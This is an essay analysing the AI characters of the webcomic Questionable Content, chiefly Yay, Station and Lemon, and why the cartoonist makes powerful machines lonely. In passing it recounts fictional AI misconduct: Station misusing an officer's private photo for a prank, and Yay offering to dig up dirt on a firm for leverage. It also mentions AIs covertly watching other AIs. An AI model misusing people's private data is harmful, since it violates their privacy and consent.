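TV Tropes describes the arrangement as alarming because Lemon can forget where she lives, though she seems good at her job. It is more worrying that somebody put a mind that needs company in charge of a reactor and apparently left it without any. The comic doesn't explain whether these AIs could be built without that need, or whether it comes with being intelligent enough for the work.

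Everyone knows where to find the AI at a power station, but few people have a reason to drop in and talk to it. Yay, by contrast, can go anywhere and had to avoid being noticed.

### Yay and Station

Yay's claim to be more powerful than Station rests on their own word, but they pride themselves on never lying, and TV Tropes observes that their claims have always turned out to be true. Station's abilities are mostly tied to the space station it runs, whereas Yay can move vast sums through the world's banks instantly, enter a locked apartment without the door code, put a human to sleep with a touch, and pull another AI into a private void to talk.

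Station has a known address and a job, and it has no need to hide. According to Skiffy & Fanty's *Comics Review*, it also owns a small but very valuable stake in the company that built it, so the millions it offered the officer were probably its own. Yay has no employer or public record, and the authorities don't seem to notice what Yay does with money.

This openness makes Station easier to correct. The officer whose private photo it misused knew who had done it and could tell it what was wrong. Yay has the stricter principle, but very few people can hold them to it, because a stranger whom Yay overhears doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

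Roko is one of them. When her non-profit was fighting a local firm, Yay offered to dig up dirt on it. This would have been close to what Station did with the photo, though for leverage rather than a laugh. But Yay asked first, and Roko said no, whereas Station heard the objection to its prank only after the harm was done. Yay was indignant at the refusal, and Jacques teased them in his note for secretly enjoying it.

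Station and Yay both want to be close to particular people, and Station seems to find this much easier. The Skiffy & Fanty review, written years before TV Tropes listed Station and Tilly as a couple, says the comic implies that Station has strong feelings for Hannelore and quietly accepts that she does not return them. Yay lacks that composure. They moved into Roko's building and are eager for Elliot to tell them anything Roko says that might show affection for them.

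### Why such powerful machines want small things

One explanation is that Jacques thinks companionship matters to any mind, however powerful. Yay is good evidence for this, because they have money, safety and free access to the world's computer networks, yet were miserable until they had someone to visit. Lemon's patients suggest that Yay is not an isolated case. The supercomputers of the Singularity also kept liking humans. Skiffy & Fanty describes the comic's AI as much smarter than people "if no wiser", and as generally wanting to be friends.

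But the sample is biased, because an AI with no interest in company would have little reason to talk to anyone in the cast. If human-level thought is only a subroutine for the big AIs, the part that chats with Roko or falls for Tilly could be small, and readers would not see what the rest wanted. The Skiffy & Fanty reviewer also mentions hyper-intelligent AIs who quietly keep an eye on other AIs, which would be a larger ambition than friendship. However, the review appeared about 300 strips before Yay confirmed that they were one mind in several bodies, so the reviewer may have taken Yay's "we" for a group.

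An AI could also lack ambition without liking anyone. According to TV Tropes, the robots put off their war against humanity indefinitely, mostly because the winners would have to be in charge and nobody wanted the responsibility.

The other explanation is that a slice-of-life comedy needs every regular character to care about everyday matters. Jacques has made at least one similar decision for practical reasons. He told Bleeding Cool that he gave Momo a human-sized body because it would make her "more of a useful character" and he could fit her into more scripts.

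Yay's history follows the same pattern. They arrived as a plot device, took a few weeks to solve a problem that had trapped Bubbles for much longer, and disappeared. An AI that powerful can't stay in the cast for long without ending everyone else's stories too. After Jacques brought them back, he gave them a name, a personal shopper and a great capacity for embarrassment, and he kept finding reasons for them not to use their power. The principle about minds also helps him. Without it, Yay could have cured Roko in an afternoon, and the comic would have lost one of its longest and most serious storylines.

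The needs of the comedy better explain the change in Yay between their first and second visits, and probably the robots' reluctance to rule, but they don't fully explain the loneliness. Yay's dogs and vanity would have kept them busy enough in a comic like this one, so Jacques didn't have to make Yay unhappy. He didn't need to make the AIs in Lemon's power stations lonely either, since they aren't regular characters and don't have to supply jokes every week. He could have made them bored, or proud of their reactors. Making them lonely too suggests that he thinks an intelligent machine would miss company, although a few AIs in one cartoonist's comic can't establish that every mind would.
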